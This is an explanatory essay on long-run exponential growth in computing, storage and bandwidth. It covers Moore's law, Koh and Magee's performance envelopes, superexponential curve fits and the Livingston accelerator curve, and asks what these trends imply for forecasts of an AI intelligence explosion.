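# Exponential growth in computation, storage and bandwidth, and whether it can sustain an intelligence explosion

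## What is growing, and what does exponential growth mean?

Information technology transforms, stores and moves information. Transforming information is computation, commonly measured by how many calculations a processor does per second. Storage is measured in units such as the gigabytes on a phone or drive, and bandwidth, the capacity to move information, in units such as the megabits per second of a home internet connection. Koh and Magee extended these three categories from information to energy, which people also transform, store and transport, in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*.

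Computation, storage and bandwidth have all grown for decades at percentage rates that few other technologies match, and this growth may span many successive technologies. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, William Nordhaus (2007) compared 253 computing devices and found that the cost of a standard calculation fell about seven-trillion-fold between hand arithmetic and the personal computers of 2006. Some researchers expect growth of this kind to help AI systems improve themselves at an accelerating rate. Others doubt it, and a fair part of the disagreement comes from people measuring different things.

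### Moore's law

Moore's law, the best-known trend in the field, is narrower than people often assume. It concerns integrated circuits, or chips, which are pieces of silicon that carry many electronic components, mostly transistors.

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore examined how the cost per component depends on the number of components on a chip. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package, so each component gets cheaper. Past some point, though, too many chips come out defective, and the cost per component rises again. The number of components that minimized this cost was about 50 in 1965. Moore observed that this number had been doubling roughly every year and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. He had drawn the trend through only five data points, covering 1959 to 1964, according to *1965*, the Computer History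 Museum's account of the origins of Moore's law.

Ten years later Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, divided the growth among three sources. Sixteen annual doublings since the first planar transistor of 1959 come to a factor of about 65,000. Larger chips contributed a factor of 20 and finer lines a factor of 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called "circuit and device cleverness", which mostly meant wasting less of the surface on isolation and wiring. Moore thought this cleverness could yield at most another factor of four, so he expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. That roughly fits the earlier figures, since larger chips and finer lines alone gave a 640-fold increase in sixteen years, or a doubling every 1.7 years.

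Both papers are about components on a chip, and neither gives a growth rate for the speed of computers, the price of storage or the capacity of networks. The popular figure of eighteen months is in neither paper, although Nordhaus attributes it to Moore's 1975 forecast. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also uses it in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), as a law about processor speed, though he notes that it is unclear what exactly Moore's law says. He therefore restated the law as exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. That is probably the more interesting claim, but it is a different one and needs its own evidence. Chip density and computer performance can grow at different rates. Nordhaus estimates that between 1982 and 2001 computer power grew 18 percent a year faster than Moore's law would indicate.

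### Four quantities that go by one name

"Computing power" can mean the performance of the best device, whatever it costs. In November 2006 that device was IBM's Blue Gene/L, a supercomputer with 131,072 processors, which Nordhaus rates as about 53,000 times as powerful as the best personal computer in the same dataset.

A record of this sort shows little about how cheap calculation has become, because a buyer with enough money can always wire more processors together. IBM's Blue Horizon supercomputer, listed at $50 million in 2002, cost roughly 34 times as much per unit of performance as a Dell personal computer from 2004. Performance per inflation-adjusted dollar is called price-performance, and even the best machine in the world can score badly on it. In *Progress towards a "more useful theory" of Engineering Innovation*, the MIT engineer Christopher Magee (2008) calls this kind of measure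 a functional performance metric, which is the output of a function divided by some input, such as bits per second per dollar. Such a metric does not depend on transistors or any other particular device, so it can be used to compare a vacuum tube with a microchip.

A third quantity is total installed capacity, the combined capacity of all devices in use. Hilbert and López (2011) tracked 60 analog and digital technologies in *The World’s Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* and estimated that the world's general-purpose computers could execute 6.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> instructions per second in 2007. That capacity had grown by 58% a year since 1986, compared with 28% for two-way telecommunication and 23% for storage. These rates reflect both better machines and more machines. If everyone bought a second phone identical to the first, the installed capacity of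 phones would double, but price-performance would not change.

Growth can also be measured by how useful the result is. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) points out that speed and cost matter to the person using a chip, while the number of transistors does not in itself. Nordhaus goes further and distinguishes speed and cost from economic welfare. As calculation gets cheaper, people put it to less valuable uses, so the value of one more calculation probably falls about as fast as its price. The economic effect also depends on the size of the sector. Computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1 percent of the US capital stock in 1945 and 2.3 percent in 2000, so the same rate of improvement did far more for the economy at the later date. Nordhaus estimates that the computer power available per hour worked in the United States rose about a trillion-fold between the middle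 of the twentieth century and 2005, but living standards rose far less.

### Exponential growth and its doubling time

Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year. If a quantity starts at $A_0$ and grows at an annual rate $r$, then after $t$ years it is

$$A(t) = A_0(1+r)^t.$$

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$\log A(t) = \log A_0 + t\,\log(1+r),$$

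which is the equation of a straight line with slope $\log(1+r)$. A logarithmic axis does this conversion on paper. It gives equal distances to equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 100 is as long as the step from 100 to 1,000, and steady percentage growth comes out straight. A steeper line means a higher rate, and a bend means that the rate has changed.

The doubling time $T$ is the time at which $(1+r)^T = 2$, so

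$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+r)}.$$

At 19% a year this gives 0.693 / 0.174, or 4.0 years. At 37% a year it gives 0.693 / 0.315, or 2.2 years. The two rates sound like neighbours, and over a decade they more or less are. Over a century they describe different worlds:

| Time elapsed | Growth at 19% a year | Growth at 37% a year | Ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5.7-fold | 23-fold | about 4 |
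| 50 years | 6,000-fold | 6.9 million-fold | about 1,100 |
| 100 years | 36 million-fold | 47 trillion-fold | about 1.3 million |

The same sensitivity makes it important to know how a growth rate is defined. Some authors report the ordinary annual rate $r$, and others report the logarithmic rate $\ln(1+r)$. The two nearly coincide for small rates (3% ordinary growth is 2.96% logarithmic), but they differ substantially at the rates common in computing. Nordhaus uses logarithmic rates throughout and warns readers about them. A logarithmic rate of 69.3% a year means doubling every year, or 100% ordinary growth, while a rate of −69.3% means halving every year, or a 50% ordinary decline. An advantage of logarithmic rates is that a halving of cost and a doubling of output per dollar get the same number with opposite signs.

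Readers of Nordhaus's results can easily mistake a logarithmic growth rate for an ordinary one. From 1945 to 1980, cost per computation fell by 37% a year in logarithmic terms. In ordinary terms, the cost fell by 31% a year, and the number of computations a dollar buys rose by 45%. Someone who took 37% as the ordinary growth rate would get a doubling time of 2.2 years instead of 1.9, and their projection over a century would be too low by a factor of about 250.

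### Faster than exponential, and slower

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works from an equation that produces several kinds of growth by changing one number. With $k$ a positive constant, and $p$ for the exponent, it reads

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^p.$$

When $p = 0$, growth is linear, and the quantity increases by the same amount in every period. When $p = 1$, growth is exponential, and the increase is proportional to what is already there, as in a population where births exceed deaths by a fixed percentage of its size each year. When $p$ is between 0 and 1, growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential.

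When $p$ is greater than 1, growth is superexponential, meaning that the doubling time shrinks as the quantity grows and the curve bends upward on a logarithmic axis. For $p = 2$, the solution is $A(t) = A_0/(1 - kA_0t)$, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, and the formula becomes infinite at $t = 1/(kA_0)$, which is called a finite-time singularity. Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field believes that a real quantity will follow the formula to infinity; the usual view is that the model stops matching reality before then.

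Superexponential growth does not have to reach a singularity, either. Ord's counterexample is $dA/dt = A \log A$. If $A$ starts above 1, the solution eventually overtakes every exponential but remains finite at every date. So a curve that bends upward on a logarithmic chart is evidence of a rising growth rate, but is not by itself evidence of a singularity.

Growth can also run into a ceiling. The standard formula for an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, is the logistic equation

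$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA\left(1 - \frac{A}{K}\right),$$

where $K$ is the ceiling. When $A$ is at one percent of the ceiling, its percentage growth rate is only one percent below that of a pure exponential. At half the ceiling the rate has halved. The early part of an S-curve is therefore almost indistinguishable from an exponential, and data from that part contain very little information about where the ceiling lies. Magee has a nice illustration. A logistic curve fitted to Moore's original data puts the ceiling below 10,000 components per chip, and by 2008 the actual figure was around a billion. The opposite mistake, running an exponential straight through a real ceiling, is just as easy to make from the same kind of data.

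### Where the intelligence explosion comes in

An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI improves AI, and each improvement speeds up the next. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which years of AI progress take months or less.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion more strictly, as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. It uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing hardware. The looser sense of "intelligence explosion" is more useful for asking what might happen, since it does not require a singularity.

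Neither definition mentions chips. Hardware trends came into the argument, which the statistician I. J. Good set out in 1965, partly because they seemed to offer a way to estimate when an intelligence explosion would happen. Bostrom estimated that matching the human brain would take between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, and extrapolated from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which he put at 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup>. With doubling times of twelve or eighteen months, the lower figure gave a date between 2004 and 2008, and the upper figure 2015 or 2024. The method is attractive because a thousandfold uncertainty about the brain is only ten doublings, which moves the date by ten to fifteen years.

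The hardware half of this forecast was fairly accurate. According to Nordhaus, Blue Gene/L was performing 2.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part) per second by November 2006, but human-level AI had not arrived. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) thought hardware extrapolation was a poor guide because software was the bigger bottleneck, since no one had come close to finding the right algorithms.

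Hardware was also expected to drive the explosion itself. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from the observation that the cost of computing halved about every four years with human computer scientists doing the work. Once machines could do that work, cheaper computing would buy more machine researchers, who would make computing cheaper still, and the halving time would shrink. Chalmers calls this kind of process a "speed explosion" and relays a simple version. Suppose that processor speed doubles for every two years of work, and that the designers are AI systems running on the processors they design. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the infinite series adds up to four years. This is the $p = 2$ curve again. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations fail somewhere before that point.

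Chalmers also points out that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion are logically independent. Machines could become faster without becoming cleverer, or cleverer without becoming faster. The two ideas reinforce each other, but evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

More recently, Chan and colleagues have distinguished advances in hardware from advances in software, meaning the data, algorithms and code that go into AI. They concentrate on software because its feedback loop is faster. A company can use an improved AI system to help develop the next one almost immediately, whereas better chips typically require years of manufacturing and construction. But software research still requires computation, because researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work. A slow supply of hardware could therefore hold back an intelligence explosion started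 by advances in software.

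## Does the general capability grow more steadily than each technology?

Gordon Moore's trend for chips starts with the planar transistor of 1959, but calculating machines are much older. Around 2000, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that Moore's law is only the latest part of a longer trend that began with machines made of gears and levers. If they are right, growth in computing need not stop when transistors stop shrinking. Forecasts would then extrapolate general capability, meaning how well the best available technology of any kind computes, stores or transmits information.

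Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, plotted how many million instructions per second $1,000 would buy for 150 machines from 1900 to 1997. Mechanical and electromechanical calculators improved this figure a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940. It improved another millionfold over the next forty years, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors. In Moravec's account, miniaturization continued throughout. Engineers first shrank the moving parts, from gears to small electrical contacts to bunches of electrons, and then shrank the switches. Smaller parts have less inertia, so they switch faster and use less energy.

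Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, drew a similar chart from 49 "famous" machines and divided it into five paradigms, or methods of building a computer. The series starts with the mechanical tabulators of the 1890 US census, followed by relays (switches that an electric current opens and closes), vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil argued that each method gives exponential growth until it exhausts its potential, and then another takes over. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 but computing to keep growing.

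Both charts curve upward on a logarithmic axis. Moravec put the doubling time at two years after the war and one year by the late 1990s, and Kurzweil had it falling from three years in the period before 1950 to one year in 2001. Growth may have run smoothly through each change of technology whether or not it really sped up, and it is the smoothness that would justify expecting growth to continue after chips stop improving.

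Moravec also answered people who expected the curve to stop, using an example from the mid-1970s. When the finest details on a chip were approaching 3 micrometres, experienced engineers wrote many articles warning that progress would soon end. The details were hardly larger than the wavelength of the light that printed them, and chips would soon produce more heat than anyone could remove. The industry then switched to shorter wavelengths, lower voltages and better insulators, some of which had existed in laboratories for years. This is good evidence that expert warnings can come too early. But all of these changes took place within integrated circuits, so they provide very little evidence about what happens when a whole technology reaches its limits.

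### Koh and Magee's test

A chart of famous machines depends heavily on who picks the machines. Koh and Magee tried to be more systematic, first for information technology in 2006 and then for energy technology in 2008. They chose functional performance metrics based on trade-offs that engineers face whatever device they use. They measured storage by information per unit of volume and per dollar, information transport by the bandwidth of a cable and by bandwidth per kilometre per dollar, and computation by calculations per second and by calculations per second per dollar.

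In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) reanalysed the information data, which they considered unrivalled in scope and reliability. The storage data cover punch cards, magnetic tape, magnetic disks and optical disks. The transport data run from single-wire cables through coaxial cables to optical fibre, and the computation data from mechanical calculators to supercomputers built from integrated circuits. Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century.

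Koh and Magee then kept only the record-setters, the points that no earlier point had beaten. A machine that came out later and performed worse dropped out. As Nagy and colleagues point out, this is a sensible way to handle patchy historical data, because a researcher who wants the record needs to know only the best machine of each period. The points that remain trace the envelope, the curve through the best performance that any technology had reached by each date. Fitting a straight line to their logarithms gave these yearly rates, with 95% margins:

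| Function | Information | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | per volume 20.8 ± 1.6%; per dollar 26.2 ± 3.1% | per kilogram 2.8 ± 0.4%; per litre 3.7 ± 0.4%; per dollar 3.1 ± 1.3% |
| Transport | bandwidth 18.9 ± 2.7%; per kilometre per dollar 19.1 ± 2.8% | power × distance 13.2 ± 2.2%; per dollar 4.3 ± 2.2% |
| Transformation | calculations per second 36.8 ± 2.7%; per dollar 30.9 ± 2.5% | power per kilogram 5.3 ± 0.9%; per litre 4.6 ± 0.3%; per dollar 6.4 ± 2.2% |

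Information technologies improved by about 19–37% a year and energy technologies by about 3–13%. Koh and Magee suggest that this is because information systems are easier to split into parts that engineers can improve separately. The gap existed before computer chips, which is evidence against the popular idea that energy technology improves more slowly because it is older and closer to its limits.

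These percentages are probably logarithmic rates. Amaya and Magee (2008) used the same method on radio in *The Progress in Wireless Data Transport* and reported the exponent of the fitted curve. If the table does the same, 36.8% corresponds to ordinary growth of 44% a year.

In the information series, Koh and Magee found no sudden break in performance when the leading technology changed, and no lasting sign of a ceiling. The energy series was similar but less regular. Alternating-current lines showed signs of levelling off, while high-voltage direct current went on to set higher records. Of the fourteen metrics, only engine power per dollar looked saturated, having improved very little in sixty years. Koh and Magee suspect that demands for fuel economy, quieter running and cleaner exhaust had made engines more expensive.

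They could not tell whether an old technology levels off before its successor appears or afterwards. This matters because Kurzweil's account requires the old technology to reach its limits first. If the successor appears first, engineers leave a technology that could still have improved, and the levelling off results from the changeover rather than causing it.

Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, go further and doubt that a technology levels off at all in the long run. They define a technological domain as the artefacts that perform one function using one body of knowledge. In their view, S-curves mostly describe a single firm, component or product generation, or a short stretch of a noisy exponential, while the record for the whole domain keeps rising at a roughly constant rate. Direct measurements support this for about thirty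 domains. The paper also gives rates for 1,757 domains, but most of those are estimates based on patent citations. Whether general capability grows more steadily than each technology therefore depends partly on what counts as one technology. It grows much more steadily than a single product generation, but may not grow more steadily than integrated circuits have over their whole history.

### A smooth envelope from technologies that all saturate

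Suppose that every technology does saturate, at 100 times the performance of the one before. A successor arrives every 15 years, starts from its predecessor's ceiling and takes 15 years to reach its own. The average growth rate of the envelope is

$$100^{1/15} - 1 \approx 0.36,$$

or 36% a year, and in sixty years performance rises a hundred-millionfold. More generally, if each ceiling is $c$ times the last and successors arrive every $\tau$ years, the rate is $c^{1/\tau} - 1$. Doubling the interval to 30 years cuts the rate to 17%.

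Now let the third technology arrive 15 years late:

| Year | Every successor on time | Third technology 15 years late |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 100 | 100 |
| 30 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 45 | 1 million | 10,000 |
| 60 | 100 million | 1 million |

There is no growth between years 30 and 45, and the sixty-year average falls to 26%. No one could have predicted this pause from the first two technologies. Growth in the middle column was steady only because the example assumed the timetable and the equal steps.

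The delay is also hard to see in the statistics. A straight line through the logarithms in the right-hand column has an $R^2$ of 0.94, meaning that it accounts for 94% of the variation in the data. Without year 45, which is a tie and so sets no record, the $R^2$ rises to 0.97. Koh and Magee's fits for information technology range from 0.88 to 0.95. Fits that good are therefore compatible with a standstill lasting a quarter of the period, and ruling one out requires looking at the gaps between records. Amaya and Magee similarly point out that a series of separate inventions looks like one continuous process on a chart covering more than a century.

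A late successor technology also has a lasting effect. In the example, every later technology arrives 15 years behind schedule, and performance stays at a hundredth of what it would have been. Singh and colleagues similarly describe the historical data as a random walk around an exponential. In a random walk with a trend, a bad stretch lowers the whole path that follows. A line fitted to past data therefore summarizes the average rate of growth, but performance that falls below the line doesn't tend to return to it.

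### How much comes from the method

Some of the smoothness comes from counting only records, because a series of records cannot fall even when capability does. The radio astronomer Ron Ekers (2009), in *Big and Small*, describes the Antikythera mechanism, a geared device from about 80 BC that calculated the phases of the Moon and predicted eclipses. The technology then disappeared for a millennium, but a chart of records would show that loss as a plateau.

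But the rule does not produce steady growth by itself. If machines had no trend and each year's best performance were an independent random draw from the same distribution, the chance that year $n$ set a record would be $1/n$. We would expect about five records in a century, with fewer than one in the last fifty years, so the envelope would flatten out. Something else must therefore explain a hundred years of continuing, roughly proportional gains.

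Sharp changes of pace can still show up under this rule. In 1890 electric lines could already transmit perhaps a hundred times as much power over distance as belts, ropes and shafts could, and growth was much faster afterwards. Radio is a clearer case. Amaya and Magee found that the record for wireless throughput grew by about 5% a year from 1895 to 1979 and by 51% a year after that. The change came with the cellular concept, which divides territory into small cells so that distant transmitters can reuse the same frequencies. A single exponential fits the throughput data poorly, with an $R^2$ of 0.65, compared with 0.98 and 0.91 when the two periods are fitted separately.

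Whether wireless progress looks steady depends on the metric. In the same study, spectral efficiency, the number of bits per second a system transmits per hertz of radio spectrum, rose by about 15% a year throughout, with no comparable break around 1979.

Batteries are another example. Lithium batteries had overtaken lead-acid batteries in energy per kilogram well before 2005, but in Koh and Magee's data no successor had yet beaten lead-acid in energy per dollar. Progress in energy per kilogram therefore came from a succession of technologies, while progress in energy per dollar came from slow improvement in a single one.

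Paper is probably the most awkward case. Koh and Magee mention that mechanical and electronic storage became cheaper than print, per unit of information, only around 1990. Their series for storage per dollar starts in 1920 and contains no printed paper, so it omits the cheapest medium for roughly its first seventy years. The cost of printing must have been falling more slowly than the cost of the machines, or they would never have caught up, so an envelope that included print would have risen slowly until about 1990 and then sharply. There are decent reasons to leave paper out, since a computer cannot rewrite a book or search it directly. But leaving it out means choosing one definition of the function over another, and here that choice determines whether the curve is smooth.

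Computation has a similar problem, because it is not obvious how many "instructions" a mechanical calculator executes. *Back to Bits* (2025) argues that the field keeps changing its performance metrics because they lack a principled foundation, and proposes basing them on Claude Shannon's theory of communication. It treats a computation as a channel and measures how many bits of information the inputs and outputs share. In principle, this could put different data types, and perhaps different kinds of hardware, on one scale.

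The bias from choosing cases in hindsight is harder to correct. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price noted that when exponential growth in a field hits a ceiling, progress may become chaotic, the field may die out, or a change of technology or organization may start a new period of growth. Ekers concludes, in what he calls a "rather simplified" summary, that the fields still active are the ones that kept growing. Anyone who picks functions that are important today and traces them back will find an unbroken chain of successive technologies, because functions without such a chain tend to lose their importance. The energy study reduces this bias a little, since it included technologies that improved slowly and one that had nearly stalled.

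The chain also leaves out the candidates that failed, so it doesn't show how many there were or how close the industry came to having no successful one. In 1998, for example, Moravec expected components based on quantum interference to begin taking over chips within about a decade, but the industry stayed with silicon transistors.

Selecting only the functions that survived guarantees that each technology eventually had a successor, but not that successors arrived at fairly even intervals or began near the level their predecessors had reached. Functions selected this way could still have had thirty-year plateaus and thousandfold leaps, and the information series have neither. The regularity therefore looks real, although the sparser stretches of the data could hide standstills of a decade or so. It also describes only past transitions between technologies.

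### The Livingston curve

Particle physics has an older envelope of the same kind, so there is a longer record of what happened after it was first drawn. Accelerators drive particles to high energies so that physicists can study their collisions. M. Stanley Livingston, who built the first cyclotron in the early 1930s, plotted the energy of each new accelerator against the year it started up. The blog post *A New Dot on the Livingston Curve* (beamjockey, 2009) quotes the result from Livingston's 1962 book with J. P. Blewett that the envelope was almost a straight line on a logarithmic scale, rising tenfold every six years. That is 47% a year, faster than anything in Koh and Magee's table.

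Particle accelerators improved in a way that closely matches Kurzweil's description. According to Ekers, each type of accelerator improved exponentially up to a ceiling, and then a new type took over, for a total gain of 10<sup>10</sup> in sixty years. Rossi (2019), in *Particle accelerators*, lists the breakthroughs that made this possible, including phase stability (which keeps particles in step), strong focusing (which keeps the beam narrow), colliding beams, and superconducting magnets.

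The unit on the vertical axis did some of the work, however. Modern versions of the chart do not plot the energy of a collider's beams. They plot the energy that a single beam would need to produce an equally violent collision with a stationary proton. Symmetry's *Livingston plot* carries a correction because the magazine had left out this explanation. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* admits to being unsure why physicists use the measure, although it does allow comparison with older machines. For two proton beams with a combined energy $E$ that meet head-on, the equivalent energy is approximately

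$$E_{\text{equivalent}} \approx \frac{E^2}{2m_pc^2},$$

where $m_pc^2$, the rest energy of a proton, is about 0.94 billion electronvolts. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva has a design energy of 7 trillion electronvolts (TeV) per beam, or 14 TeV in total. On the Livingston chart it appears at about 100,000 TeV. Because the formula squares the collision energy, a tenfold rise every six years on the chart is a tenfold rise every twelve years in the energy of the collisions themselves.

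Even in these generous units, growth fell below the exponential trend. The Tevatron near Chicago produced collisions at 1.8 TeV in 1986, almost exactly as Livingston's rule predicted. Another 36 years at the same pace would have multiplied the equivalent energy by a million. The LHC reached 13.6 TeV in 2022, a gain in equivalent energy of only 57-fold, or 12% a year. The United States had begun building a 40 TeV machine, the Superconducting Super Collider, which would have kept up with the trend until about 2002, but Congress cancelled it in 1993.

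AI Impacts models the same kind of data on particle energy as a single exponential and finds no jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress. This is consistent with the slowdown, because the test detects only sudden leaps ahead of the trend, and a late or missing successor does not produce one.

Accelerators did keep improving in luminosity, which determines how many collisions a machine produces. Physics Today's *Particle beams behind physics discoveries* reports that luminosity has doubled about every four years since the 1970s at the highest-energy colliders. The coming upgrade of the LHC should raise its performance threefold by increasing the beam currents, focusing the beams more tightly, or both. This growth could also be plotted as an exponential, but it would be a different and slower curve than Livingston's.

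Cost seems to be a large part of why the original curve bent. Ekers relays Price's observation that research fields get around limits on their resources by moving from individual researchers to institutes, then to national facilities, then to international ones. The LHC is already an international facility, so this way of funding a bigger machine is mostly exhausted. Someone extrapolating the curve in 1986 would have had more than fifty years of nearly straight data, covering several changes of technology, but their forecast for 2022 would have been wrong by a factor of about 17,500.

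## Is the long-run curve an exponential?

The Livingston curve eventually bent downwards. Long records of computing have so far bent upwards on a logarithmic chart, which is also a departure from exponential growth. Koh and Magee's straight lines fitted their information series quite well, but a straight line can also fit a gentle bend, and a fifty-year extrapolation depends on whether the bend is there.

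### From hand calculation to the personal computer

Nordhaus's record, which goes back to about 1850, does not look like a single exponential. To put a clerk and a personal computer on one scale, he set the speed of hand calculation equal to one, which is roughly the speed of someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. Almost every commercial machine before the Second World War could only add, so he rated machines from those years mainly by addition speed and assumed that people multiplied by repeated addition. For computers built between the war and about 1975, he used a formula that Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation had calibrated against the performance of different machines on real applications. For later machines he used benchmarks, standard sets of programs that testers time on different computers.

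Errors could build up along a chain of measures like this, so Nordhaus checked the result directly. A colleague ran 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on a Dell personal computer. By this test the machine was 470 billion times as powerful as hand arithmetic, compared with 410 billion times by the chained index. The two figures are close for a comparison spanning a century, although the test covers only arithmetic. For modern workloads, the choice of benchmark matters more. Two benchmarks run on the same 30 personal computers over eleven months showed improvement of 38% and 24% a year.

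The total gain between hand calculation and 2006 was between 1.7 trillion-fold and 76 trillion-fold, depending on the standard. The figures near the top of the range compare the cost of computation with wages, which rose faster than other prices. The pace varied enormously:

| Period | Logarithmic rate per year | Ordinary growth in computation per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 1940s | about 3% | about 3% | 23 years |
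| 1945–1980 | 37% | 45% | 1.9 years |
| After 1980 | 64% | 90% | 1.1 years |

Before the Second World War, computing improved about as fast as the rest of the economy. A statistical test put the break in 1944, though it could not rule out nearby years. At 3% a year from 1945, computing would have become about six times cheaper by 2006. It actually became hundreds of billions of times cheaper. Growth also varied after the war. It slowed to 22% a year in the 1970s, for reasons Nordhaus could not establish, and then sped up again. The rapid growth after 1980 came from improving one kind of machine, built around microprocessors descended from a 1971 Intel chip, so growth can speed up without a new technology.

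The data from before 1945 are weak. Nordhaus found reasonably reliable prices and performance for only 12 early devices, and estimates for the same early machine differ by as much as a factor of three. An error that large, spread over the ninety years before 1940, would change the growth rate by only about one percentage point a year, too little to hide growth at the post-war rate. The choice of machines and measures is a bigger problem. Moravec's chart shows calculators improving a thousandfold per dollar between 1900 and 1940, or about 19% a year. On those figures, growth sped up more gradually, with a much smaller break around 1944. In both Nordhaus's and Moravec's data, computing improved faster after the war than before it.

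### Curves that reach infinity

Nagy and colleagues tested whether the growth rates in Koh and Magee's six information series were constant. An ordinary straight-line fit assumes that the logarithm of performance follows a straight line and that the deviations from it are independent of one another. Neither assumption held. They therefore allowed neighbouring deviations to be correlated, and replaced the straight line with a more flexible curve:

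$$y(t) = \bigl(1+\lambda(\alpha+\beta t)\bigr)^{1/\lambda}.$$

Here $y$ is performance and $t$ is time, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the level and the pace. The shape depends on $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the formula turns into the exponential $e^{\alpha+\beta t}$. Differentiating it gives

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = \beta\,y^{1-\lambda},$$

which is Ord's growth equation with $p = 1-\lambda$. A positive $\lambda$ therefore means slower-than-exponential growth, and a negative $\lambda$ means that the doubling time shrinks as performance rises.

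When $\lambda$ is negative, the expression inside the outer brackets falls towards zero as time passes. The exponent $1/\lambda$ is negative too, so performance rises as the expression falls, and it becomes infinite when the expression reaches zero. Setting $1+\lambda(\alpha+\beta t)=0$ and solving for $t$ gives the date of the singularity:

$$t = -\frac{\alpha+1/\lambda}{\beta}.$$

With $\lambda=-0.1$, $\alpha=0$, $\beta=0.1$ and time in years, performance starts at 1 and would double in 6.9 years at its initial growth rate. This doubling time shrinks by about 25 days each year. By year 50, performance is 1,024 and the doubling time is three and a half years. By year 90, performance is 10 billion and the doubling time is eight months. In year 100, the formula gives infinite performance.

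The fitted $\lambda$ was statistically significantly below zero in all six series, so Nagy and colleagues rejected a constant growth rate in each. The margins of error on the singularity dates were too wide for the dates to be useful, and real performance would have to diverge from the curve before those dates.

Other curves that bend upwards fit about as well. A piecewise exponential is two straight segments on a logarithmic chart, joined at a point fitted to the data. Kurzweil's double exponential has a growth rate that itself grows exponentially, but it remains finite at every date. Nagy and colleagues compared the curves using the Bayesian information criterion, which favors a close fit and few parameters. The piecewise curve did better than the hyperbolic one (the formula above with negative $\lambda$) on five of the six series, and the double exponential did worse than the hyperbolic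 one on four. The differences among these three were too small to rank them with any confidence, but the plain exponential was clearly worse.

Two curves can fit the same past data and give very different forecasts. Suppose that in the example above growth stopped accelerating in year 80 and continued at the rate it had reached by then. The data up to year 80 would be the same as on the hyperbolic curve. But by year 95 performance would be about 580 times lower than on that curve, and in year 100 it would be large but finite.

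It is also unclear why a piecewise curve should have only two pieces, and Nagy and colleagues expect it to forecast poorly for this reason. Unlike Nordhaus, they do not treat the breakpoints as technological revolutions. Their result does not show when the acceleration happened. If a series' growth rate rose once, decades ago, and has been constant since, the series would still fail a test for a constant rate over its whole length. Rejecting the exponential is therefore only weak evidence that growth was still speeding up when the data ended.

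The paper suggests a mechanism for hyperbolic growth. Suppose an innovation has many requirements and is complete only when the slowest one is met. With enough nearly independent requirements, the completion date tends to follow one of three standard probability distributions. Let $F(t)$ be the probability that the innovation has arrived by time $t$. If its unit cost is proportional to $-\log F(t)$, then performance per unit of cost follows the curve above. A negative $\lambda$ corresponds to a distribution with a latest possible date, by which the innovation is certain to have arrived and its cost has fallen to zero. The singularity in this model therefore comes from assuming that a technology becomes free once it is certain to have arrived, which is hard to believe of anything that uses materials and energy.

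### Tuomi and Kurzweil

Kurzweil has long described progress in information technology as exponential. Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) argued that even chips had not progressed that way. Tuomi uses "exponential" strictly, to mean growth by the same percentage in every period.

Intel's microprocessors fail this test. The company's first, in 1971, had 2,250 transistors. Doubling every 18 months would have given about 1.5 billion by 2000, but the Pentium 4 of that year had 42 million. Doubling every two years would have given 52 million, which is fairly close, but growth between those dates was irregular. Tuomi found a doubling time of about 22 months in the first decade, about 33 months after the 80386 processor appeared, and about 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. Speed ratings stopped rising for about three and a half years from 1982.

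Anyone drawing such a chart also has to choose a date for each chip, and that choice can leave plenty of room to make the points line up. For example, a 16-kilobit memory chip was available in 1976, but its shipping volumes would place it around 1983.

Tuomi's argument about prices is weaker because it contains an arithmetic error. Economists adjust computer prices for quality by estimating what a machine with the same features would have cost in different years. On the estimates Tuomi cites, adjusted desktop prices fell by 18% a year from 1976 to 1989, 34% a year from 1989 to 1994 and 41% a year from 1994 to 1999. Tuomi converts these into halving times of about 50, 28 and 24 months, and concludes that the cost of computing never halved every 18 months. But those are the doubling times for prices rising at the same rates. A price that falls by 41% a year is at 59% of its starting level after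 one year and halves in about 16 months. The correct halving times for the two earlier periods are about 42 and 20 months. On these estimates, then, prices in the late 1990s halved faster than the popular claim of every 18 months, although the large changes in pace still support Tuomi's point about irregularity.

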